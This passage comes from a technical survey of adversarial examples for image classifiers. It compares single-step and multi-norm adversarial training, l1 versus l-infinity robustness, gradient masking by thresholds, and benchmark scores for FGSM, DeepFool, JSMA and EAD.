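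| Pan's penalties and reset | 50.5% | 27.2% | 20.5% | 1.05 |
| PGD | 50.5% | 26.9% | 19.8% | 2.0 |

Some methods are less reliable than their average results suggest. NuAT is among the best on CIFAR-10 but fails on the two harder datasets. Pan's method did not collapse in any of four CIFAR-10 runs, but Pan notes that with so few runs, the true collapse rate could still be as high as 53%. The method also needed different penalty weights for each dataset, and searching for them adds to the computation required. Pan also helped design LIET and the benchmark, so an independent replication would be valuable.

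For smaller perturbations, single-step methods were already sufficient in 2020. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found little difference between single-step and PGD training on CIFAR-10 up to ε = 6/255, and plain FGSM training did not collapse on ImageNet at 2/255 or 4/255. At 16/255 on CIFAR-10, random-start FGSM training reached only 22.2% robust accuracy even with early stopping, compared with 30.7% for PGD training. GradAlign narrowed this gap, but the 2026 benchmark covers only 8/255, so it does not show whether the newer methods close it.

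Robustness also depends on the dataset. Teymourian and colleagues measured robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 on PathMNIST, a set of medical images. SORA reached 35.5%, while N-FGSM and AAER, two earlier single-step methods that work on CIFAR-10, reached 1.9% each. The earlier methods used the best settings from their original publications. Teymourian and colleagues searched for better settings but found none that worked well on PathMNIST without a significant loss on other datasets such as CIFAR-10.

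## Networks trained to resist one norm and attacked in another

The methods in the previous section train networks to resist ℓ∞ perturbations, and the robust accuracies given there are for ℓ∞ attacks, but an attacker can use a different norm. On CIFAR-10, networks trained in ℓ∞ misclassify most images under a standard ℓ1 attack. Training in another norm also leaves networks vulnerable to some attacks outside that norm.

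### How the norm balls overlap

A norm ball is the set of all perturbations up to a given size. CIFAR-10 images have 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 coordinates, and the usual limits for them are 8/255 in ℓ∞, 0.5 in ℓ2 and 12 in ℓ1. If a perturbation changes k coordinates, its sizes satisfy

‖δ‖₁ ≤ √k · ‖δ‖₂ ≤ k · ‖δ‖∞,

with equality when all k changes are equally large. A perturbation that changes every coordinate can therefore be tiny in ℓ∞ and very large in ℓ1.

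| Perturbation of a CIFAR-10 image | ℓ0 | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual limit | none | 12 | 0.5 | 0.031 |
| All coordinates change by 8/255 | 3,072 | 96 | 1.74 | 0.031 |
| All coordinates change by 0.009 | 3,072 | 27.7 | 0.5 | 0.009 |
| One coordinate changes by 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Twelve coordinates go from 0 to 1 | 12 | 12 | 3.46 | 1 |

An FGSM step at the usual ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 has an ℓ1 norm eight times the usual ℓ1 limit. Within that ℓ1 limit, an attacker could change at most 382 coordinates by 8/255 each, or twelve coordinates by the full range, which is 32 times the change the ℓ∞ limit allows per coordinate.

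These inequalities also show how much protection is guaranteed to carry over from one norm to another. If a network resists every perturbation within the limit in the first column, the other columns give the largest size in each norm up to which it must also resist every perturbation.

| Resists everything up to | Guaranteed ℓ1 size | Guaranteed ℓ2 size | Guaranteed ℓ∞ size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 in ℓ∞ | 0.031 | 0.031 | 8/255 |
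| 0.5 in ℓ2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.3/255 |
| 12 in ℓ1 | 12 | 0.22 | 1/255 |

Perfect robustness at the usual ℓ∞ limit thus guarantees robustness to ℓ1 perturbations only up to a size that is less than 0.3% of the usual ℓ1 limit. Only the last row guarantees any ℓ0 robustness. Since no coordinate can change by more than 1, a network that resists all perturbations up to an ℓ1 size of 12 also resists any change to twelve coordinates. Conversely, robustness to changes in k coordinates does not guarantee robustness to an attack that changes k + 1 coordinates, however slightly.

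On a linear classifier, the most damaging perturbation is at a corner of the ball, and the corners of the ℓ∞ and ℓ1 balls each lie far outside the other ball. Comparing the balls by volume can therefore mislead, because attacks do not choose random points. A random point in the ℓ∞ ball has an ℓ1 norm of about 48, with a standard deviation of 0.5, so practically none of the ℓ∞ ball lies inside the ℓ1 ball. About 37% of the ℓ1 ball lies inside the ℓ∞ ball, leaving aside the limits on pixel values.

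The guarantees are only lower limits, so a network may resist much larger perturbations, but this has to be tested by experiment.

### EAD against an ℓ∞-trained MNIST network

Mądry and colleagues trained their MNIST network with PGD at an ℓ∞ limit of 0.3, meaning that no pixel could change by more than 0.3. The network classified 98.8% of unaltered digits correctly and 89.3% under their strongest attack at that limit. They then released the code and invited others to attack the network in a public challenge under the same limit.

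Sharma and Chen (2017), two of EAD's designers, dropped that rule in *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples*. To attack the defended network without using its gradients, they trained three undefended networks with the same architecture, searched for perturbations of 1,000 test digits that fooled all three, and tested the resulting images on the defended network. For EAD they used β = 0.01, the largest value they tried, and confidence parameters κ from 10 to 70. For PGD and BIM they tried ℓ∞ limits from 0.1 to 1 and reported the smallest one that gave the highest success rate.

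The table shows how often the defended network gave a randomly chosen target label, how often it gave any wrong label, and the average sizes of the successful untargeted perturbations.

| Attack | Targeted success | Untargeted success | ℓ1 / ℓ2 / ℓ∞ size |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 68.5% | 99.9% | 270.5 / 13.3 / 0.80 |
| BIM | 75.1% | 99.8% | 199.4 / 10.7 / 0.90 |
| Carlini–Wagner, κ = 10 | 1.1% | 4.9% | 23.2 / 1.7 / 0.42 |
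| Carlini–Wagner, κ = 30 | 69.4% | 71.3% | 51.0 / 3.7 / 0.76 |
| Carlini–Wagner, κ = 50 | 92.9% | 99.1% | 78.7 / 5.6 / 0.94 |
| EAD, κ = 10 | 27.4% | 39.9% | 19.2 / 2.6 / 0.80 |
| EAD, κ = 30 | 85.8% | 94.5% | 34.3 / 4.2 / 0.97 |
| EAD, κ = 50 | 98.5% | 99.6% | 57.7 / 5.8 / 1.00 |

PGD's high untargeted success means little, because an attacker who can change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image uniformly grey, as Mądry and colleagues had already pointed out. The EAD result is more informative. The challenge allowed each pixel to change by up to 0.3, and changing all 784 pixels by that much gives an ℓ1 size of 235 and an ℓ2 size of 8.4. At κ = 50, EAD fooled the network on nearly every digit with perturbations that were on average much smaller than this in both norms, although their largest single-pixel change was more than three times the challenge's limit.

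Sharma and Chen concluded that ℓ∞ should not be the only measure of visual distortion. They compared digits altered by EAD and PGD in which the largest pixel change was similar, and the EAD digits looked much cleaner. They based this comparison on sample images rather than a test with people. The EAD images also came from attacks at κ = 10, where 60% of untargeted attempts failed.

A defence built for changes of up to 0.3 has arguably not failed if a change of 0.8 defeats it. Mądry and colleagues had said that they were focusing on ℓ∞, and had named broader measures of visual similarity as an important direction for future work. Sharma and Chen respond that the limit itself is unrealistic, since a real attacker has no reason to stay within it. They also tried to widen the defence by retraining the network at larger limits. At 0.3 it reached 91.1% accuracy under PGD, but from 0.4 upwards its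 accuracy fell to about 11% even on unaltered digits, roughly what a network scores by giving every digit the same label. Only the run at 0.4 is informative, because from 0.5 upwards the attacker can erase the image and failure is inevitable.

The objection is sound for the ℓ∞ claim, which EAD did not refute. But Mądry and colleagues had also reported that the network kept "quite good accuracy" under ℓ2 attacks, even at a size of 4.5, where they thought the changes might confuse a person. At κ = 30, EAD fooled the network on 94.5% of digits with perturbations whose ℓ2 size averaged 4.2. The network was therefore far less resistant to ℓ2 attacks than it had seemed, and its first layer explains why it had seemed resistant.

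### Protection by thresholds

When Mądry and colleagues inspected their network, they found that it used only 3 of the 32 filters in its first layer. Each of the three had a single non-zero weight, so it did not combine neighbouring pixels. It computed

z = max(0, a(x − t))

for each pixel x, with a positive constant a and a threshold t. The filter outputs zero for every pixel darker than t and passes on only the excess for brighter ones.

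Most pixels in an MNIST digit are black. With t = 0.3 and a = 1, an ℓ∞ attack can raise a black pixel to at most 0.3, which leaves the output at zero, so the attack can only affect pixels that contain ink. If an ℓ1 attack instead turns one black pixel white, the output jumps from 0 to 0.7, as it would for a real ink pixel. The threshold is therefore a good defence only against attacks that change each pixel by at most 0.3.

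The threshold also hides this weakness from gradient attacks. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) explain that the derivative of z is zero for every pixel below t, so an ℓ1 or ℓ2 attack that starts from the original digit gets no gradient signal that a large change to a black pixel would help. The loss resembles a step function, flat until the pixel crosses the threshold. Within the ℓ∞ ball those pixels never cross it, so ℓ∞ PGD results remain reliable.

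Decision-based attacks, which use only the predicted label, exposed the gap in robustness between norms. In *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019) trained a network with the same architecture to resist ℓ∞ attacks, then tested it with both gradient-based and decision-based attacks. Its robust accuracy was 90.3% at an ℓ∞ size of 0.3, but 13.6% at an ℓ2 size of 2 and 4.2% at an ℓ1 size of 10.

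EAD avoided the masked gradients because Sharma and Chen computed its perturbations on undefended networks. Their results for different values of β also fit the threshold explanation. A threshold removes small changes to black pixels but lets large ones through, so a perturbation concentrated in a few large changes should transfer better. When β was raised from 0.0001 to 0.01 at κ = 10, the average ℓ1 size fell from 23.5 to 19.2, the largest change rose from 0.49 to 0.80, and untargeted success rose from 5.7% to 39.9%.

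Thresholds alone do not make a network robust, even against ℓ∞ attacks. Mądry and colleagues built the features they had found into a network by hand, without adversarial training, and a simple PGD attack fooled it on every test digit.

### Can one network resist several norms?

Tramèr and Boneh proved that for some data no classifier can resist both ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks. In their example, the label y is +1 or −1, and each input has one strong feature and d weak ones. The strong feature, x₀, equals y with a fixed probability of at least one half and −y otherwise. The weak features are each normally distributed with mean yη and standard deviation 1, where η is a constant divided by √d. A single weak feature is almost useless for predicting the label, but the sum of all d can predict it well.

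- A classifier that uses only x₀ keeps its accuracy under any ℓ∞ perturbation smaller than 1, but an ℓ1 attack can change x₀ alone and defeat it.
- A classifier that adds up the weak features withstands ℓ1 perturbations up to a size of the order of √d, but an ℓ∞ attack can shift every weak feature by 2η, which is tiny when d is large.

Combining the two kinds of feature does not solve the problem. An ℓ∞ attack can lower each weak feature of a class +1 input by 2η, which gives the weak features the distribution of class −1 while x₀ still points to +1. An ℓ1 attack of size 2 can reverse x₀ in a class −1 input, which produces exactly the same distribution. A classifier cannot tell the two altered inputs apart, so whichever label it gives is wrong for one of them. Its error averaged over the two attacks is therefore at least 50%, no better than giving every input the same label.

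Tramèr and Boneh caution that what is unavoidable for such simple distributions may be avoidable for real images, which are more complicated. They therefore also trained networks against several norms, in two ways. The "max" method attacks each training image in every norm and trains on the example with the highest loss, while the "avg" method trains on all the examples. Both multiply the computation by roughly the number of norms.

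The CIFAR-10 experiments limited perturbations to 4/255 in ℓ∞ and 7.8 in ℓ1. Networks trained separately for each norm reached robust accuracies of 71.0% in ℓ∞ and 66.2% in ℓ1. If joint training did not reduce robustness, one network could reach 66.2% against an attacker who picks the more damaging norm for each image. Joint training with the "max" method reached 61.1%. On MNIST, joint training reached only about 50%, partly because these networks also learned thresholds. Thresholding gave a lower training loss against gradient-based ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks than genuine resistance did. PGD training can therefore lead to gradient masking, as FGSM training can.

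An attacker can also mix norms within one perturbation, spending a share s of the ℓ1 limit ε₁ and the remaining share of the ℓ∞ limit ε∞. On a linear classifier this lowers the score by at most

s · ε₁‖w‖∞ + (1 − s) · ε∞‖w‖₁.

The mixed attack's effect is a weighted average of the two pure attacks' effects, so it never exceeds the larger of them. In the four-pixel example, an attack with an ℓ1 limit of 0.4 and one with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.2 each lower the score by 1.6, and so does any mixture of the two. On the CIFAR-10 network, mixing reduced robust accuracy slightly, from 61.1% to 58.0%.

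### Multi steepest descent and its cost

Maini and colleagues found that the "max" and "avg" methods often favour one norm at the expense of another. Their alternative, multi steepest descent (MSD), builds a single perturbation from steps in different norms:

1. From the current perturbation, take one PGD step in each norm and project the result onto that norm's ball.
2. Compute the loss at each of the resulting points.
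3. Keep the point with the highest loss and repeat from there.

The perturbation can therefore move from one ball to another during the attack, whereas the earlier methods run a separate attack in each. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results at limits of 0.03 in ℓ∞, 0.5 in ℓ2 and 12 in ℓ1. An image counts in the last column only if the network resisted every attack in all three norms.

| Training | Unaltered images | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | All three |
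|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ only | 83.3% | 50.7% | 57.3% | 16.0% | 15.6% |
| ℓ2 only | 90.2% | 28.3% | 61.6% | 46.6% | 27.5% |
| ℓ1 only | 73.3% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 7.9% | 0.0% |
| "Max" | 81.0% | 44.9% | 61.7% | 39.4% | 34.9% |
| "Avg" | 84.6% | 42.5% | 65.0% | 54.0% | 40.6% |
| MSD | 81.1% | 48.0% | 64.3% | 53.0% | 47.0% |

Compared with ℓ∞ training, MSD lowered ℓ∞ robustness by 2.7 points and accuracy on unaltered images by 2.2 points, but tripled the robust accuracy against all three norms. Its accuracy on unaltered images was 9.1 points lower than that of the ℓ2-trained network. The table cannot show how much ℓ1 robustness is lost with MSD, because the ℓ1-only network is a poor baseline. That network resisted ℓ1 PGD reasonably well but not decision-based attacks.

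The trade-off is much larger on MNIST. MSD reached 58.4% robust accuracy against all three norms, compared with 42.1% for "max" and 34.9% for "avg", but its ℓ∞ robust accuracy was only 62.7%, compared with 90.3% for ℓ∞ training alone. The MSD network had fewer threshold filters, which helped against decision-based ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks and probably explains much of the loss in ℓ∞ robustness.

### Published defences outside their training norm

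In July 2026, Scionis and colleagues measured 30 published defences in all four norms, using ensembles of minimum-norm attacks on 1,000 images per network. The table shows robust accuracy for some of the 20 CIFAR-10 networks at the usual limits.

| Training norm | ℓ1, size 12 | ℓ2, size 0.5 | ℓ∞, size 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ (ranked first in ℓ∞) | 7.8% | 62.7% | 66.7% |
| ℓ∞ (ResNet-18) | 4.4% | 65.3% | 57.4% |
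| ℓ2 (ResNet-18) | 43.6% | 77.1% | 44.0% |
| ℓ1 | 51.7% | 62.2% | 35.7% |
| ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ (Maini and colleagues) | 40.3% | 58.9% | 36.0% |
| ℓ0 (the better of two) | 0.3% | 7.4% | 0.0% |

Twelve of the 20 networks were trained in ℓ∞. One had zero robust accuracy in all three norms. The other eleven kept 51% to 68% robust accuracy in ℓ∞ and 58% to 70% in ℓ2, but only 4% to 15% in ℓ1. Training in ℓ∞ therefore protects against ℓ2 perturbations far larger than the guaranteed size of 0.031, but gives very little protection in ℓ1. The four networks trained in ℓ2 had more even results, with 27% to 44% robust accuracy in ℓ1 and 30% to 44% in ℓ∞.

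The two ℓ0-trained networks ranked first and fourth against ℓ0 attacks and close to last against attacks in every other norm. ℓ0 training limits the number of pixels that can change, so it never exposes a network to small changes spread over the whole image. An ℓ1 limit of 12 allows such changes, of almost one grey level in every coordinate.

Maini and colleagues' network ranked third in ℓ1, fifteenth in ℓ∞ and second in ℓ0, a norm it had not been trained to resist. Its robust accuracies were 5 to 13 percentage points lower than in the original tests. Stronger attacks explain most of the drop, although the ℓ∞ perturbation limit was also slightly higher, at 0.031 instead of 0.03.

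Networks trained in the same norm can differ widely in their robustness to attacks in other norms. All ten ImageNet networks were trained in ℓ∞, and two of them would look equivalent on an ℓ∞ benchmark, with 45.3% and 46.1% robust accuracy at 4/255. At an ℓ1 size of 40, the first kept 8.1% and the second 36.1%, and at an ℓ2 size of 3 they kept 4.8% and 25.6%.

### ℓ1 attacks with a cap on each coordinate

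The ℓ1 attacks in these tests can make large changes to a few coordinates, which an ℓ∞ limit forbids. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat tested how much the attacks depend on such changes in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (October 2026). They kept the ℓ1 limit and added a cap c, between 2/255 and 64/255, on the change to any single coordinate. After each step, the attack applies the projection from APGD-ℓ1, with the allowed change to each coordinate reduced to at most c.

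A linear classifier shows how much the cap should weaken an attack. With an ℓ1 limit of B, the best uncapped attack moves the score by B times the largest absolute weight. With a cap of c per coordinate, the best attack changes the B/c coordinates with the largest absolute weights by c each, and the score moves by B times the average of those absolute weights. In the four-pixel example, B = 0.6 and c = 0.3 lower the score by 0.6 × 3 = 1.8, compared with 2.4 without the cap. For B = 4 and c = 32/255, the attack needs about 32 coordinates, or 1% of a CIFAR-10 image. If their weights are similar in size, the cap weakens the attack only slightly.

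Shirian and colleagues ran three attacks, APGD-ℓ1, FMN and Tramèr and Boneh's SLIDE, on six ordinary networks for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The main ℓ1 limits were 4 for the small images and 20 for ImageNet. For each of the 18 combinations they looked for the tightest cap that kept at least 95% of the uncapped attack's success. It was never below 2/255 or above 32/255. At these caps:

- the attacks kept a median of 97% of their success;
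- the median largest change fell by 80%;
- the effective number of changed coordinates, ‖δ‖₁² / ‖δ‖₂², nearly tripled. This measure is 1 when a single coordinate changes and k when k coordinates change equally.

In 8 of the 18 combinations, the cap was at or below the usual ℓ∞ limit (8/255 for the small images and 4/255 for ImageNet). Ordinary networks therefore have many adversarial examples in the region where the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ balls overlap, and ℓ1 attacks produce large single changes mostly because they don't cap the size of each change.

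The attack has to account for the cap during the search. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 with a cap of 16/255, APGD-ℓ1 fooled the network on 92.2% of images. When Shirian and colleagues instead ran it without a cap and clipped the finished perturbations, it succeeded on 46.7%. FMN succeeded on 91.9% with the cap in the search and 3.8% with clipping afterward. Clipping left part of the budget unused, as it did in the early ℓ1 versions of PGD.

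The 97% figure is specific to these attacks, and the best possible attacks might give a different one. On an ImageNet vision transformer, APGD-ℓ1 succeeded on 63.5% of images without a cap and 78.8% with a cap of 32/255. Every capped perturbation is also allowed without the cap, so the uncapped search must have missed many adversarial examples. A weak uncapped attack inflates the share of success kept under a cap. With more thorough versions of APGD-ℓ1 and FMN on the ResNet-18, however, the capped attacks still kept about 96% of the uncapped success.

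Spreading the changes also brought the altered photographs closer to the originals on LPIPS and DISTS, two measures that use neural networks to estimate visual similarity. For APGD-ℓ1 on an ImageNet ResNet-50, a cap of 4/255 reduced the median LPIPS distance by 68%. Sharma and Chen had found the opposite on MNIST, judging by eye that a few altered pixels looked cleaner than noise across the whole image. Besides using different types of image, Shirian and colleagues kept the ℓ1 limit fixed, while in Sharma and Chen's comparison PGD's perturbations had a much larger ℓ1 size than EAD's.

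Results were more mixed for adversarially trained networks. Shirian and colleagues tested four of them with APGD-ℓ1 and SLIDE, and the median cap that kept 95% of the attacks' success rose from 8/255 to 64/255. The cap was 32/255 for APGD-ℓ1 on an ℓ1-trained network and 64/255 for both attacks on the MSD network. On two ℓ∞-trained transformers, one for CIFAR-10 and one for ImageNet, none of the caps kept 95% of APGD-ℓ1's success. This is expected from the geometry, because ℓ∞ training has already removed many adversarial examples from the overlap, so the attack has to make changes larger than the ℓ∞ limit. But SLIDE kept 95% of its success on the same ImageNet transformer with a cap of 4/255, so the result depends on the attack as well as the network.

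## How the four attacks compare under equal conditions

FGSM, DeepFool, JSMA and EAD solve different problems. The last row of the table gives each attack's perturbation on the four-pixel classifier, with ε = 0.3 for FGSM, the usual 2% stretch for DeepFool, single darkened pixels for JSMA and a true ℓ1 weight of 2/7 for EAD.

| | FGSM | DeepFool | JSMA | EAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | most damage within ε | smallest perturbation | fewest changed pixels, up to a cap | smallest perturbation, by a penalty method |
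| Norm | ℓ∞ | ℓ2, with versions for other norms | ℓ0 | ℓ1 plus squared ℓ2 |
| Gradient used | cross-entropy loss | gap between the original class's logit and each other logit | every logit separately | logit margin plus squared ℓ2 size |
| Aim | any wrong class, or a chosen one | any wrong class | a chosen class | any wrong class, or a chosen one |
| Steps | 1 | usually fewer than 3 in the original tests | one per changed pixel or pair | 9,000 in the original tests |
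| Cost of a step | one forward and one backward pass | one forward pass, and one backward pass per class | the same as DeepFool, plus a score for every pair of pixels | one forward and one backward pass |
| Stops | after its one step | at the first wrong label | at the target label, at the cap, or when no usable pixels remain | after a set number of steps, keeping the best result |
| Perturbation | (−0.3, 0.3, −0.3, −0.3) | (−0.371, 0.185, −0.093, −0.093) | (−0.6, 0, 0, 0) | (−0.429, 0.143, 0, 0) |

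Each attack produces the smallest perturbation in its own norm: FGSM in ℓ∞ (0.3), DeepFool in ℓ2 (0.435), EAD in ℓ1 (0.571) and JSMA in ℓ0 (1). A fair comparison on real networks therefore has to treat each norm separately.

### Why the original results are not comparable

The original papers measured different things. Goodfellow and colleagues reported error rates under FGSM at one ε per dataset, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues reported average distances for DeepFool. Papernot and colleagues counted how often JSMA reached a chosen class within a cap on changed pixels, while Chen and colleagues averaged the sizes of EAD's successful targeted perturbations. The number of gradients computed per image ranged from one for FGSM to 9,000 for EAD.

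Small differences between networks also matter, as Combey and colleagues found when JSMA succeeded less often on a slightly more accurate MNIST network.

An untargeted comparison can make a targeted attack look worse than it is. In *SparseFool*'s CIFAR-10 tests, JSMA changed 2.4 times as many pixels as SparseFool and took 15.5 times as long. But JSMA had to aim for a randomly chosen class, even though any wrong label counted as a success. It might have needed fewer pixels with an easier target.

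Some results also include images with pixel values outside the valid range. The ℓ1 version of DeepFool, which ignored this range, fooled VGG-16 on almost every ImageNet photograph by changing an average of 0.037% of the pixels. After the pixel values were clipped to the range, only 13% of the images still fooled the network.

Even on one network, the choice of measure can reverse a ranking. Sheatsley and colleagues recombined parts of known attacks into 576 attacks and ranked them by the perturbation size at which accuracy on MNIST fell below 1%. DeepFool cut accuracy steeply with very small ℓ2 perturbations but never brought it below 1%, so it ranked 136th of 192 ℓ2 attacks. The Carlini–Wagner attack, which did reach that threshold, ranked 69th despite being only moderately effective at most perturbation sizes.

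### How AttackBench scores an attack

Cinà and colleagues designed their 2025 benchmark, AttackBench, to remove these differences. It covers 102 implementations of 20 attacks. Every attack on a network gets the same images and at most 2,000 queries per image, each a forward or backward pass. After that, the benchmark returns only correct predictions and zero gradients, so the attack cannot progress further. The benchmark keeps the smallest successful perturbation from the whole run, even if the attack's own code returns a later, larger one. All attacks are untargeted, and nearly all run with their library's default settings.

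Fixed-budget attacks such as FGSM need a search over ε. In ℓ∞ the search starts at one grey level and doubles ε until the attack succeeds, then repeatedly halves the range. On the four-pixel classifier, FGSM would fail at every step up to 32 grey levels and succeed at 64, just above the true distance of 63.75.

The distances give a curve of robust accuracy at every perturbation size, and a stronger attack has a smaller area under its curve. For each image, the benchmark also takes the smallest perturbation that any attack found. These pooled results form a reference curve, which reaches zero at some size ε₀. With A for the area under a curve up to ε₀, and R for the network's ordinary accuracy times ε₀, the *optimality score* is

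(R − A_attack) / (R − A_reference).

An attack that matches the reference on every image scores 100%, and one that never succeeds within ε₀ scores 0%.

Suppose the smallest known perturbations for four images have sizes 1, 2, 3 and 4. Then R is 4 and the area under the reference curve is the average size, 2.5. An attack whose perturbations are all twice as large succeeds on only the first image below ε₀ = 4, so the area under its curve is 3.5 and its score is (4 − 3.5)/(4 − 2.5), or 33%. If the fourth image needed a perturbation of size 10 instead of 4, the same attack would score 75%. Because the score depends on the perturbation size that the most robust image needs, a score of 50% does not mean that the perturbations are twice as large as necessary, and scores in different norms are only loosely comparable.

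### The scores

The table gives average scores over five CIFAR-10 networks, using the best implementation of each attack.

| Norm | Attack | Score | Top-ranked attack | Its score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | FGSM, with a search over ε | 62.9% | APGD-t | 97.6% |
| ℓ∞ | DeepFool | 46.8% | APGD-t | 97.6% |
| ℓ2 | DeepFool | 40.6% | DDN | 92.9% |
| ℓ1 | EAD | 70% | PDPGD | 93.2% |
| ℓ0 | JSMA | none | σ-zero | 98.4% |

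APGD-t runs APGD toward several wrong classes in turn and keeps the best result. The benchmark lists JSMA, but Cinà and colleagues give no score for it. On ImageNet, EAD scored 90.7%, ranking fifth among ℓ1 attacks, and APGD ranked first with 98%.

FGSM beats DeepFool in ℓ∞, which is surprising because DeepFool takes the same kind of step and can then correct it. The scores for the individual networks explain most of this result.

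| CIFAR-10 network | FGSM, ℓ∞ | DeepFool, ℓ∞ | DeepFool, ℓ2 | EAD, ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 56.2% | 67.0% | 67.2% | 82% |
| Certified defence | 84.1% | 79.5% | 57.6% | 61% |
| Adversarial training aimed at unseen attacks | 62.1% | 27.0% | 27.1% | 48% |
| Defence that obscures gradients | 51.8% | 0.9% | 0.9% | 83% |
| Adversarial training with data augmentation | 60.3% | 59.7% | 50.0% | 86% |

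DeepFool did better than FGSM on the undefended network and about equally well on the last one. Its average is low mainly because it failed almost completely on the network with obscured gradients. Without that network, its ℓ∞ average would be 58.3%, compared with 65.7% for FGSM.

EAD's average also depends on which networks are tested. It did well on three of the five CIFAR-10 networks, and its five scores average 72%, slightly more than the published 70%. It scored 90.7% on the ImageNet set, which contains one undefended network and three adversarially trained ones.

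### Why DeepFool and FGSM score low

DeepFool stops as soon as the network misclassifies the image, whereas DDN and PDPGD keep shrinking the perturbation after their first success. DeepFool therefore usually leaves most of its queries unused. In ℓ2, the Foolbox version used between 101 and 181 of its 2,000 queries per image on four of the five networks. On the certified network, it used nearly all of them and still failed on 7% of the images.

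On the network with obscured gradients, DeepFool fooled every image in ℓ2, but its perturbations were so large that it scored only 0.9%. The likely reason is that DeepFool sets its step length by dividing the gap between two logits by the size of the gradient, so a gradient that is far too small makes the step far too long. The original code of FAB, which also jumps to a predicted boundary, scored only 1.4% on this network in ℓ2. APGD uses only the direction of the gradient and scored up to 95.8%.

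On the adversarially trained network where DeepFool scored 27%, FAB scored about 97% in ℓ2. FAB also uses a linear prediction of the boundary, so that approach does work on this network. DeepFool lacks FAB's continued search and its pull back toward the original image.

FGSM made about 40 forward and 20 backward passes per image, including the search over ε. More passes would at most shorten the perturbation, because every trial moves along the same line from the original image, apart from clipping. On 2.4% of images, moving along that line did not produce a wrong label at any ε.

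Cinà and colleagues found that nearly all of the top-ranked attacks rescale or project the gradient, so its raw size does not determine the step, and that none of them keeps a fixed step size. APGD, for example, is close to FGSM repeated with shrinking steps, and its original version scored 97.5% in ℓ∞.

### The same attack in different libraries

An attack's score can depend as much on its implementation as on the algorithm. EAD scored 70% in Foolbox and 53.3% in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART). ART's version made about five backward passes for every forward pass and reached the limit after 334 forward passes, so it probably had too few iterations to converge. It fooled the network with obscured gradients on 47% of the images, while Foolbox's version fooled it on all of them.

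The limit of 2,000 queries is tight for EAD, whose original tests took 9,000 iterations per image, or about 18,000 queries. It is unclear how much of the limit Foolbox's version used, because the benchmark's summary gives an average of 1,846 queries, while the tables for individual networks give between 442 and 727.

DeepFool implementations differ more in reliability than in quality. In ℓ2, the original code and Foolbox's version both scored 67.2% on the undefended network, but the original fooled the network on 96.3% of the images and Foolbox's version on all of them. ART's version used all 2,000 queries, fooled the network on 78.1% of the images and scored 47.9%. Torchattacks' version crashed on some batches because of an indexing error.

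The largest gaps are between implementations of APGD. On CIFAR-10 in ℓ1, the original code scored 90.9% and ART's version about 26%. ART restarts the attack five times by default, which uses up the queries before the search can try smaller perturbations. On ImageNet in ℓ∞, the original code scored 39.1% and the version in AdvLib, another library, scored 97%. The original used the cross-entropy loss, while AdvLib used the logit-difference loss that Croce and Hein designed for APGD. A reported improvement over "APGD" or "EAD" is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper names the library and the settings.

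### JSMA in other comparisons

Sheatsley and colleagues ranked JSMA about 30th of 192 ℓ0 attacks on MNIST. It had to change 17% of the pixels to bring accuracy below 1%, while the best attack needed 10%. They tested an untargeted version that could brighten or darken pixels. Replacing its saliency score with DeepFool's step formula, or using the gradient directly, almost always improved the attack.

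Combey and colleagues compared untargeted attacks, including one that combines the maximal and weighted versions of JSMA, on 1,000 traffic sign images. They allowed changes to at most 3.7% of the values.

| Attack | Success rate | Average number of changed values | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted JSMA | 91.4% | 20.7 | 1.0 hours |
| Maximal JSMA | 98.4% | 19.0 | 2.1 hours |
| Weighted maximal JSMA | 99.4% | 15.5 | 1.8 hours |
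| Carlini–Wagner ℓ0 | 97.8% | 13.6 | 72 hours |

JSMA changed about 50% more values than the Carlini–Wagner attack but was 72 times as fast. The averages cover only successful attempts, so the figure for untargeted JSMA leaves out the images that were hardest for that attack.

JSMA does worse when it may change each value only slightly, because it loses its main advantage, the ability to push a few pixels all the way to black or white. *AutoAdversary* (2022) reports targeted attacks on CIFAR-10 under two such limits. At 8/255 per value, JSMA reached the target in 78.9% of attempts and changed 441 of the 3,072 values on average, while the paper's own attack always succeeded and changed 320. At 16/255, JSMA succeeded in 97.3% of attempts and changed 248 values, compared with 100% and 131 for the paper's own attack.

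Newer work often leaves JSMA out of its comparisons. For example, *Sparse-PGD* (2024), which attacks CIFAR-10 networks by changing up to 20 pixels, lists SparseFool, PGD₀ and SAIF as its white-box baselines. No published test seems to have run JSMA and σ-zero under the same query limit, so the difference in their performance is unknown.

### Limits of the pooled reference

The reference curve in AttackBench shows the smallest known perturbations, but smaller ones may exist. Marro and Lombardi compared a pool of attacks with the exact minimum on small networks, but nobody has such a check for large ones. All the attacks in AttackBench use gradients, so a defence that makes gradients misleading could cause all of them to miss the same nearby adversarial examples.

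The size of the pool also differs by norm. On CIFAR-10, Cinà and colleagues ran 42 implementations in ℓ2 but only 6 in ℓ0. An attack that sets most of the reference distances will score close to 100%, however far those distances are from the true minimums. σ-zero's 98.4% therefore shows that it clearly beat the few other ℓ0 attacks, the best of which scored 85.3%. A stronger new attack would lower every existing score.

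Scores are harder to trust when an implementation fails. On the undefended network in ℓ∞, the Torchattacks version of APGD made one forward pass and no backward passes, so it cannot have attacked anything. It "fooled" 5.2% of images, about the share that the network misclassifies without an attack. By the formula it should score 0%, but its listed score is 66%, higher than FGSM's. When Cinà and colleagues ran the attack on one image at a time, it worked and scored about 98%. FGSM, DeepFool and Foolbox's EAD all fooled at least 97% of images on average, so this problem should affect their scores much less.

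### AutoAttack and the 2026 ensembles

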